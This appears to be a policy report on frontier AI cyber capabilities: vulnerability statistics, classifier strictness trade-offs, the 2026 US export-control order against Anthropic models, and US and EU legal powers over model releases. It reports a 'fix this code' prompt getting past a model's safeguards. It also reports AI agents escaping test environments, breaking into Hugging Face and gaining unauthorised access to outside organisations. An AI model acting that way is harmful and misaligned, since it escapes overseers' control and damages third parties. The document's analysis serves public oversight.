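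Small technical details can change a request's risk rating. People often ask how to make a script run automatically when someone logs into Windows. Fewer people have a good reason to ask the same about a Cisco network device, where malicious software is also harder to detect. Established classifications of attack techniques put both requests in the same category, but this framework rates the Cisco request as riskier.

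The framework has weaknesses, which Linder and colleagues acknowledge. Experts sometimes disagree about the ratings, and rating requests one at a time can miss an attack split across several requests. The framework also leaves each developer to decide how much risk to accept.

### Which side has gained so far

The number of known software flaws has risen sharply. By 13 November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs (numbered public records of software flaws) that year, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). The website CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the new records to searches with AI. VulnCheck could link only 442 to Anthropic, so most of the surge came from other researchers and companies.

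Attackers have exploited a shrinking share of these flaws. The table gives VulnCheck's figures from Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*.

| Measure | Earlier | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exploited flaws as a share of new CVEs | 2.7% (second half of 2023) | 1.4% |
| Exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication | 29% (2025) | 23% |
| Median time from publication to evidence of exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days |

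The share fell because the number of CVEs rose by 45% compared with the previous six months, while the number of exploited flaws rose by 10%. Defenders had slightly more exploited flaws to patch and less time to patch them.

Garrity also examined 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the overall share. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be from 0.7% to 2.2%, so AI-found flaws might be anything from half as likely to one and a half times as likely to be exploited as other flaws.

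Google's figures are less reassuring. Greig reports that Google's analysts counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by about two-thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. VulnCheck counted 495 in six months, so the two evidently use different definitions, and combining their totals would be misleading. Google's analysts attribute the increase to attackers quickly exploiting selected high-risk flaws, rather than to a large number of previously unknown ones.

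### Flaws reported and flaws fixed

Finding a flaw improves security only if somebody fixes it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard and a ledger tracking what happens to the flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models find in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 the dashboard gave these totals:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
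| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reported findings directly to maintainers, some without an independent check. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of all reported findings. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how many flaws it can report, and that it has confirmed flaws it has not yet had the capacity to pass on.

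VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. It counts only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September, and calls the result a staggering failure. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why this count is lower than Anthropic's 629. VulnCheck counted findings marked "fixed" in the ledger, while Anthropic counted every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report.

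The larger figure has also kept growing, so repairs are continuing, though slowly. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) puts the figure at 421 in September, which means maintainers patched about 208 more flaws in roughly two months.

VulnCheck probably also misread the 1,654 duplicates it found in the ledger. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of the company's own findings, but VulnCheck took the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. That worry is still reasonable, because Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

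VulnCheck's argument about the burden on maintainers is better supported. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real covers only the 17% that outside firms reviewed, and it counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Since late October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public because it receives so many.

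Checking flaws more thoroughly before reporting them might help. Cornelißen's project used AI to find 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects and verified each one before reporting it. He says maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The sample is small and he is describing his own work, but Stenberg's experience with curl also suggests that unchecked reports waste maintainers' time.

### What the figures cannot show

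The ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits repairs that companies in Project Glasswing make to their own products. Anthropic says one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. If so, the ledger understates what defenders have gained. It also overstates the gain in one respect, because a released patch doesn't protect anyone until people install it.

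Exploitation figures include only attacks that somebody noticed. Garrity warns that evidence of exploitation often appears months or years after a flaw becomes public, so the 1.4% may rise. The number of CVEs also depends on how diligently people record flaws. Garrity links part of the growth in exploited CVEs since 2024 to security companies that began recording many more flaws in WordPress plugins.

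VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen points out, and Anthropic sells the models, so both have a commercial interest in how people interpret the figures. None of the figures isolates the effect of releasing a particular model. To measure that effect, researchers would need to know which attackers used which models and what they would have done without them.

Garrity concludes that giving defenders access to advanced models currently helps them more than it helps attackers. The evidence is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The evidence shows much more clearly that defenders can now find flaws faster than they can repair them.

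### How strict a classifier should be

A developer can release a model widely and use a classifier to block its most dangerous uses. But a classifier that catches more attackers also interrupts more honest users.

Suppose that a model receives one million requests and 1,000 of them are malicious. The classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

Malicious requests blocked: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

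Harmless requests blocked: 999,000 × 0.05 = 49,950

Share of blocked requests that are harmless: 49,950 ÷ (990 + 49,950) ≈ 98%

The classifier labels 95% of all requests correctly, but nearly everyone it blocks is innocent, because harmless requests outnumber malicious ones by 999 to one.

The developer can make the classifier more lenient or stricter. These settings are also hypothetical:

| Setting | Malicious requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Malicious requests that get through | Harmless requests blocked |
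|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 1% | 100 | 9,990 |
| Middle | 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 |
| Strict | 99.9% | 15% | 1 | 149,850 |

Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one stops 90 more malicious requests and blocks 39,960 more harmless ones, or 444 for each malicious request stopped. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one stops only nine more malicious requests and blocks another 11,100 harmless ones for each. The strict setting makes sense only if the average malicious request does more damage than blocking 11,100 harmless ones.

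Anthropic chose strict classifiers for Fable 5. It says they block ambiguous requests, such as those to find vulnerabilities, as well as harmful ones. The safety margin, meaning the probably harmless requests that are blocked as a precaution, is much larger than for any earlier model. The classifier Anthropic added after the June order is stricter still.

Each interruption disrupts the user less than a refusal would, because the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's figure of more than 99% for the new classifier refers only to the one technique that Amazon reported, unlike the 99% in the example. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what share of all malicious requests the classifiers catch.

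The average false-alarm rate doesn't show which users get the false alarms. Suppose that 40,000 of the 999,000 harmless requests come from people doing security work, and that the classifier flags 90% of those but only about 1.5% of the others. The overall rate is still 5%, but security workers, who make 4% of the harmless requests, get 72% of the false alarms. A stricter classifier can therefore weaken defence even if most users hardly notice it.

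Content-based rules could reduce this problem by allowing requests to find and repair flaws while blocking requests to turn those flaws into working attacks. Linder and colleagues rate a request to scan code and propose fixes as quite common among legitimate users, so a fairly permissive policy under their framework would probably allow the kind of request that Amazon's researchers used. An attacker could still work out the flaw from the fix. The developer has to accept that risk or interrupt much useful work, unless it can identify trusted users and give them more freedom.

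### The argument that the order hurt defenders

Katie Moussouris, the security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's research, thinks the government mistook defensive work for an attack. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that defenders need a model to repair a flaw, explain why the repair matters and write a test to confirm it works. The prompt that got past Fable 5's safeguards, "fix this code", was such a request. She thinks removing the model's ability to do this work would make it worse at defence.

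She compares the order with an earlier mistake. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among countries, added restrictions on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered people who reported vulnerabilities or responded to attacks. Moussouris served on the US expert group that spent years renegotiating the text and won exemptions for defensive work.

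Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique she thought unfixable, but it also interferes with harmless coding, much as she predicted. Her argument is strongest for repair and testing, where the ledger suggests defenders most need help. Maintainers already have more reported flaws than they can fix, and a model that only finds flaws adds to that backlog.

Stamos, who organised the open letter of 15 June, told Hendrix that every good coding model has to recognise individual flaws. He said the skill to worry about is building complete working attacks, which Amazon had not claimed to get from Fable 5. He wants written rules that restrict models only for that skill, and he wants the government to give more American defenders access to the best models.

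Stamos also thinks defenders need models for more than finding bugs. Attackers will keep finding unpatched flaws, so companies must detect intrusions and respond to them faster. He said Fable 5 had looked very promising for this work. In one example from Anthropic, Mythos Preview helped a bank in Project Glasswing stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

It is harder to show that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. Stamos himself said it was lucky that Fable 5 had been available so briefly, because few companies had come to depend on it. He thought withdrawing Opus 4.8 would have caused much worse disruption. He works for an AI security start-up, Corridor, so he has a professional interest in access to these models. With Mythos 5, though, the immediate loss fell mainly on defenders, because the order took the model away from vetted partners who were using it for defence, while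 criminals had never had authorised access to it.

### The argument for hardening systems first

Officials accepted that loss because, as one of them had told Axios, the government wanted to harden its own national security systems first, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic had used similar reasoning when it restricted Mythos Preview in April.

Whether a few weeks is enough depends on how quickly defenders can install fixes. Suppose that fixes already exist and that half of the machines still at risk install them every h days. After a delay of t days, the share of machines with the fix is

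1 − 0.5^(t/h)

If h is 90 days, roughly the three months Moody's found, a three-week delay protects about 15% of machines and a six-month delay protects about 75%. But if a government concentrates on a small number of systems and h is seven days, a three-week delay protects about 88% of those systems.

The officials' argument is therefore much stronger for a few critical federal systems than for the whole economy. Such speed can be realistic in urgent cases. Garrity describes guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that recommends patching the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days. But the calculation assumes that somebody has already found and repaired the flaws, and the June order deprived Glasswing partners of a model for doing so. The partial restoration of 26 June, which returned Mythos 5 to selected defenders first, suited the aim of hardening systems better than the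 original order did.

Officials also never published a list of what they needed to harden or criteria for when the work was finished, so nobody outside the government can tell whether the extra weeks achieved anything.

### Why biology is different

The case for releasing a model with strong cyber skills relies on defenders being able to use it to fix the flaws it finds. That case is weaker in biology, where defences take much longer to build than a software patch. A vaccine needs development, trials, manufacture and distribution, and then people have to agree to take it. Even the exceptionally fast Covid-19 effort took about eleven months from publication of the virus's genome to the first authorisations of fully tested vaccines.

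If half of the missing protection takes three years to build instead of 90 days, the same formula gives about 1% of the protection after a three-week delay, about 11% after six months and 75% after six years. The three-year figure is an assumption, but even a much faster programme would not be ready within the few weeks that officials mentioned in June.

Some defences work against many pathogens, so defenders don't have to predict which one an attacker will choose. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check. Persuading or compelling every supplier to check orders is slow, and a better AI model does little to speed it up.

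The balance between harmless and malicious requests probably differs as well. Almost every programmer needs to fix bugs, whereas few people need detailed help with making a pathogen more dangerous. A strict classifier for pathogen requests therefore blocks fewer useful ones, and each malicious request it misses could do far more damage. In the earlier calculation, stopping one malicious cyber request took 11,100 interruptions, which is a lot, but that many might be acceptable to stop a request that would help someone start an epidemic.

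Strict limits can still hinder the researchers who develop vaccines and treatments, because they also ask about dangerous pathogens. Bengio and colleagues call the general difficulty an "evidence dilemma", since governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait for proof. Officials have more reason to restrict a model before the evidence is complete when the risk is biological. Defenders can still patch many of the flaws that attackers use after a mistaken release of a model with strong cyber skills, but a vaccine might arrive only when an outbreak was well under way.

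## The legal powers used to stop or delay a release

In June 2026 no federal statute set rules for releasing AI models, so the US Commerce Department used export-control law to hold back a model. Congress wrote that law mainly for goods, software and technical data that leave the country. The department's order ended before any court decided whether the law authorized it.

### How the June order worked in law

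The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the Commerce Department to control exports of dual-use technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. Normally BIS puts an item on a public list, and companies then apply for a licence to send it to certain countries. BIS can also require a licence without first listing the item, by sending a company an "is-informed" letter.

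BIS has regularly used these letters to limit sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains, and public rules have often followed. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, a breadth Just Security calls unprecedented.

According to Mayer Brown, the letter rested on two provisions:

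- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act** allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the regulations** allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The military-intelligence provision fits the order badly, because concern about Chinese or Russian spies does not obviously justify cutting off Canadians. The letter did not argue, as officials could, that a hostile service can recruit or impersonate users anywhere. Mayer Brown thinks the risk had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but knows of no earlier case in which BIS used this provision against all foreigners.

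Section 4817, which covers emerging technologies, requires the government to identify the technologies before controlling them, through a process that involves the Defense, Energy and State departments and includes a period for public comment. Commerce may then impose an interim control by informing a company that it needs a licence. The form of the June order was therefore acceptable, but it is unclear whether models like Anthropic's had gone through the identification process.

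Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. According to S&P Global, he said other departments review licence applications but do not have to approve is-informed letters. Such letters may usually work that way, but section 4817 may still have required an earlier step. Kessler also denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it reflected the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done this analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. The public has not seen the evaluation, and Anthropic says CAISI's own researchers praised the safeguards.

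The senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

### Whether using a model online is an export

According to Mayer Brown, the order was new in two ways. BIS treated the model itself as a controlled item, whereas earlier rules had covered only weights or source code. It also treated internet access to the model as an export, although the model stayed on its servers and users received only its answers.

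BIS had previously taken the opposite view, concluding in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that a customer who uses software remotely, without receiving the software or its source code, has not received an export. Technology companies still rely on these opinions, which remain on BIS's website. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators think it lacks that power now.

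The same problem affects the deemed-export rule, which applies only when someone "releases" technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites BIS's 2016 statement that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question never sees its weights, design or code.

The department's best answer is probably that access to Fable gives away some of the underlying technology if a competitor can train a similar model on its answers, a process called distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can work out the source code from it with much effort. Harvard Law Review argues that, by the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model count as a release under the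 rule.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that a model's answer might itself count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. This theory avoids the argument about release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But the June letter restricted two whole models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make. An order based on this theory would have to be much narrower, perhaps covering only working attack code.

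In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein concluded that the legal authority was plausible and the facts were unclear. The Harvard Law Review essay is more sceptical and calls the order's legal backing novel and uncertain. The sceptics seem to have the better case on ordinary users, because the government's own published opinions weigh against applying the order to them. The order had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign engineers, since someone who works directly with the weights probably does receive controlled technology. Yet these engineers were among the first people Lutnick exempted.

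The government had weakened its own position in May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would rescind a January 2025 rule and stopped enforcing it. The rule, issued by the Biden administration, would have put the weights of advanced closed models on the control list. Sanctions law would have been hard to use instead, because Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead define the dangerous capabilities in technical terms and publish a temporary control for every model that has them.

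### How far a court could review the order

The first challenge came from Legion LegalTech, a customer based in America with employees in Canada, which had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that it exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The department lifted the controls a week later and Legion dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of its lawyers as saying that every company building on American AI still "faces the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

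Courts normally dismiss a case as moot once the government has withdrawn the measure, because there is nothing left to order, and export cases often end this way. In 2007 the State Department ended its policy of refusing one exporter's licence applications while the exporter's appeal was in progress, and the D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed the appeal as moot. The government also argued mootness in a long dispute over computer files for 3D-printed guns, after the State Department had stopped regulating their export (*Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al*, U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023). Courts can make an exception for short-lived measures that are likely to recur. Because of Legion's withdrawal, no judge considered whether the June order qualified for this exception.

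Even a faster lawsuit would have faced limits. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn agency decisions as arbitrary. Anthropic's main complaint, that the government's evidence was thin, is therefore hard to bring before a judge. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond what Congress authorised. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a federal appeals court interpreted a similar exemption in an older export law as allowing both arguments. The dispute over whether access is an export concerns what Congress authorised, but judges accept such a claim only when the government has clearly exceeded its authority.

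### Free speech and stopping publication in advance

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that stop someone from publishing rather than punish them afterwards. Whether this protects a model depends on which parts of it count as speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people use it to write, but not its weights.

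The nearest precedent is a 1990s case about an encryption program called Snuffle. The US government required its author, Daniel Bernstein, then a student, to get a licence before publishing it. A district court agreed with him that source code is speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit distinguished source code, which people read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. The case left no binding precedent. Model weights also look more like object code, because people can't read billions of numbers as an argument.

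Mark and Scher think a licensing scheme for models would probably survive a free-speech challenge if it had proper procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof there. The June order had no deadline, and the department did not have to go to court. These omissions would be hard to defend if a judge decided that access to Fable 5 was protected speech. Mark and Scher support restrictions on dangerous models, so their doubts about the legal obstacles carry some weight.

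No court has ruled on this objection to the June order. The objection would be strongest if the government forbade a developer or researcher to publish a model together with its code and an explanation of how it works. Suspending a commercial service looks more like ordinary business regulation.

### Rules on agency procedure

Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them before the rule takes effect. Export controls are largely exempt from this process. The exemption makes sense when a shipment could leave tomorrow, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could also use it to set policy for a whole industry through a series of private letters.

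The major questions doctrine may limit that. Courts applying it expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher think an agency would therefore need new legislation before it could license AI models in general. It is less certain whether the doctrine applies to a letter about two models. The government could describe the letter as an ordinary export decision, while a challenger would point to the hundreds of millions of people who lost access.

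A company could also claim that it was entitled to notice and a hearing. Mark and Scher think this claim poses little danger to a new licensing scheme if the law states clearly when a developer gains a right to release its model. Anthropic would have had a stronger claim than a developer still waiting for approval, because Fable 5 was already on sale and, by the company's account, officials gave it 90 minutes. No judge has considered this claim or applied the major questions doctrine to an order against a model.

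### Informal pressure and purchasing power

Officials can also ask a company to delay or limit a release without ordering it to. This failed with Anthropic in the day before the order, but OpenAI agreed in late June to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group whose members it disclosed to the government. OpenAI called this a "short-term step". Officials can make such a request by phone and without evidence, and a company that agrees has no order to challenge. A request also puts more pressure on a company when officials have just acted against one that refused. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for early government access. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the resulting mixture of requests and company-specific measures a "shadow AI policy", and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls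 it de facto licensing.

The government can also use its purchasing power to limit a model's use. The Pentagon's supply-chain designation let the government stop its own agencies from using Claude and pressure contractors to stop using it too. Such a designation can cost a developer a great deal of money, but it did not stop Anthropic from launching Mythos Preview and Fable 5 afterwards.

### State laws and California's suit against OpenAI

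State safety laws mostly regulate what developers disclose. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report certain serious incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation but cannot use the Act to block a release. The first public dispute came within weeks, when a watchdog group said OpenAI had broken the law over its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI denied the claim, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026).

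California used older and broader laws against OpenAI after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the public. He may have relied on these laws partly because the state's new AI safety law treats loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt in the break-in.

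Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment they could escape from. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The complaint also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, redacted messages and a "smattering" of public information. The state still has to prove these allegations.

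OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards.

California wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it give up profits from the practices in question, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it instead found that the company had misled a million Californian customers and counted each customer as a violation, the total would be $2.5 billion.

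The court order would matter more for future releases than the money. A judge could require better isolation of test environments or outside monitoring, and OpenAI would have to comply while developing its next models. But the state sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and a trial could take years. Fifteen states had already joined to demand information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Such a lawsuit can punish a developer and deter others, but it comes too late to stop the release or test that caused the harm.

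### What the European Commission can do

The European Union has written down most of the powers that Washington had to improvise. Its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to meet certain obligations since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out how the Commission's AI Office can escalate:

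1. **Information (Article 91).** The office can demand technical documents and other records.
2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the documents are not enough, the office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the model and its source code.
3. **Measures (Article 93).** The office can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

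The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts 3% at over €9 billion. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing to provide information even if the model is safe.

The Act requires more evidence than the June order did. To restrict a model for the danger it poses rather than for a broken rule, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The company can challenge the decision in the EU courts, which can also cancel or reduce a fine. The company can instead offer commitments, and the Commission can make these legally binding and close the case. Anthropic's settlement with the US government also included promises, but the government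 has published no comparable document that would let outsiders check whether Anthropic keeps them.

These steps take time and staff. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes informal technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice". Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, 38 of them in its safety team. Politics could also slow enforcement. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

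### The EU investigations and the research exemption

The first test of these powers concerns events inside laboratories. In October the AI Office sent formal information requests to OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, and to Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the office considered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

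On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Commission's more cautious reply that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. As of 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal case.

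The companies' strongest defence is probably Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Lawyers told reporters in October that this put both incidents outside the Commission's powers. Bloomberg's sources suggested the Commission might still be able to act, because the break-ins could show that the companies had failed to assess risks properly during internal research.

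The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. The agents' accidental escape into the real world hardly fits that definition. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that the Act could apply once a company puts a system to use internally, even if the company never sells it. On that reading, the Act would cover a model that employees use for their daily work, but might not cover one that exists only in a test.

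The agents in the Hugging Face case ran mostly on an internal research model but partly on GPT-5.6 Sol. The Commission would have an easier argument about Sol, because a developer's duties continue after a model goes on the market. The break-in happened about three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began, although the duties themselves had applied for almost a year. If the courts accept the broad reading of the exemption, the Act will cover products much better than the experiments used to develop them.

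### Comparing the levers

| Lever | Speed so far | What it can do | Evidence officials need | How a developer can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request | Hours or days | Persuade a developer to wait | None | It can refuse, but there is no order to appeal |
| Is-informed letter | About a day | Stop exports, which in June meant a complete shutdown | The department's own judgement of the risk | Licence application, or a lawsuit on narrow grounds |
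| Supply-chain designation | Immediate once issued | Remove a model from government work | An official finding of a security risk | Lawsuit |
| California's AI safety law | Not yet tested | Penalise broken safety plans and missing reports | Proof of a violation | Trial and appeal |
| Lawsuit after harm | Four months to file | Change a company's practices and impose penalties | Proof at trial | Trial and appeal |
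| EU AI Act | Four months without a formal case | Test, restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines | A breach, or an evaluation showing serious risk | EU courts |

The faster powers require less evidence, and their use is harder to appeal. Only the is-informed letter has proved quick enough in an emergency to take a model off the market against its developer's wishes. Its legal basis is also the most doubtful, at least when officials use the letter against an online service.

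### Open-weight and foreign models

Export controls can apply to an American open-weight model only before its developer publishes it, because the regulations exempt software already widely available to the public. Even the Biden administration's rule on weights exempted published ones. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that this gave developers a reason to publish. An order to stop an upload would be the closest modern equivalent of Bernstein's case, so the free-speech objection would be strongest for open-weight releases, which are the hardest to reverse.

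A Chinese developer that publishes its own model exports nothing from the United States, so BIS cannot use an is-informed letter to make it withdraw the model. BIS can restrict the developer's supply of chips and computing power, which may delay its next model. The US government also has a separate emergency power over foreign technology that enters the country. It could use this power to stop American businesses from buying access to a Chinese online service, but would struggle to enforce it against files that people have already downloaded. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading and that the United States should concentrate on regulating it at home.

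Government purchasing rules work equally well against foreign and open-weight models, because an agency can stop its staff from running a model no matter who made it. A state can sue a foreign developer that does business there, though it may have trouble collecting a penalty from a company with no American assets.

The EU's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Act excuses open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risks. Researchers who publish weights can also lose the research exemption. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that even academics who post their models on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face may become liable under the Act.

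The Commission could therefore fine Z.ai or Moonshot over an unsafe open-weight release, or order either company to stop offering the model in Europe. The fine would be difficult to collect if the company did little business there. A recall order could remove the official download page, but copies on users' machines would still work, and anyone outside the EU could keep sharing them.

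## Government review before release

No American law requires a developer to show a model to the government before releasing it. On 2 June 2026, ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed an order under which the government asks developers to volunteer their models and has up to 30 days to review them. He had already rejected a stricter version, cancelling its signing ceremony on 21 May over concerns that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". According to The Next Web, that draft would have made review compulsory, allowed 90 days for it and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models.

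### What the executive order provides

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), applies to any model that officials designate a "covered frontier model". Officials must develop a classified set of tests of advanced cyber capabilities and decide which results make a model covered. The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

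The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen would not be covered if its hacking skills were only ordinary.

Under the order, a developer can do three things:

1. **Ask for a designation.** The developer can approach the government while it is still building a model and find out whether the model is covered.
2. **Give the government access.** Officials can use a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
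3. **Help choose trusted partners.** The developer and the government together select organisations that will get the model early, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order's 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", though people often describe them as the last month before a public launch. The order sets no limit on how long those partners can then have the model before the public does. Anthropic's Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before Fable 5 went on general sale. If a developer added a nine-week head start to a full 30-day government review, the public would wait about 93 days, slightly longer than the review that Trump had rejected.

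The Treasury, the NSA and CISA are jointly responsible for designing this process. The Commerce Department is only consulted, through NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI, the department's own testing centre. But ten days later, Commerce used its export powers.

The order also requires the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, with AI companies and infrastructure operators taking part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to keep organisations from scanning the same software twice, confirm the flaws they find, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches. Releasing a model to trusted partners first protects other people only if somebody fixes the flaws those partners find, and open-source maintainers have fallen far behind on Anthropic's reports.

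Another provision gave officials 30 days, until 2 July, to prioritise the defence of national security systems. That deadline is consistent with an official's remark on the night of the shutdown that hardening those systems might take a few weeks. The Commerce Department lifted its controls two days before the deadline, which may be a coincidence.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework on time and presented it to leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August, but decided not to publish it. The public has learned about it from people who attended or were briefed, and from a lawsuit.

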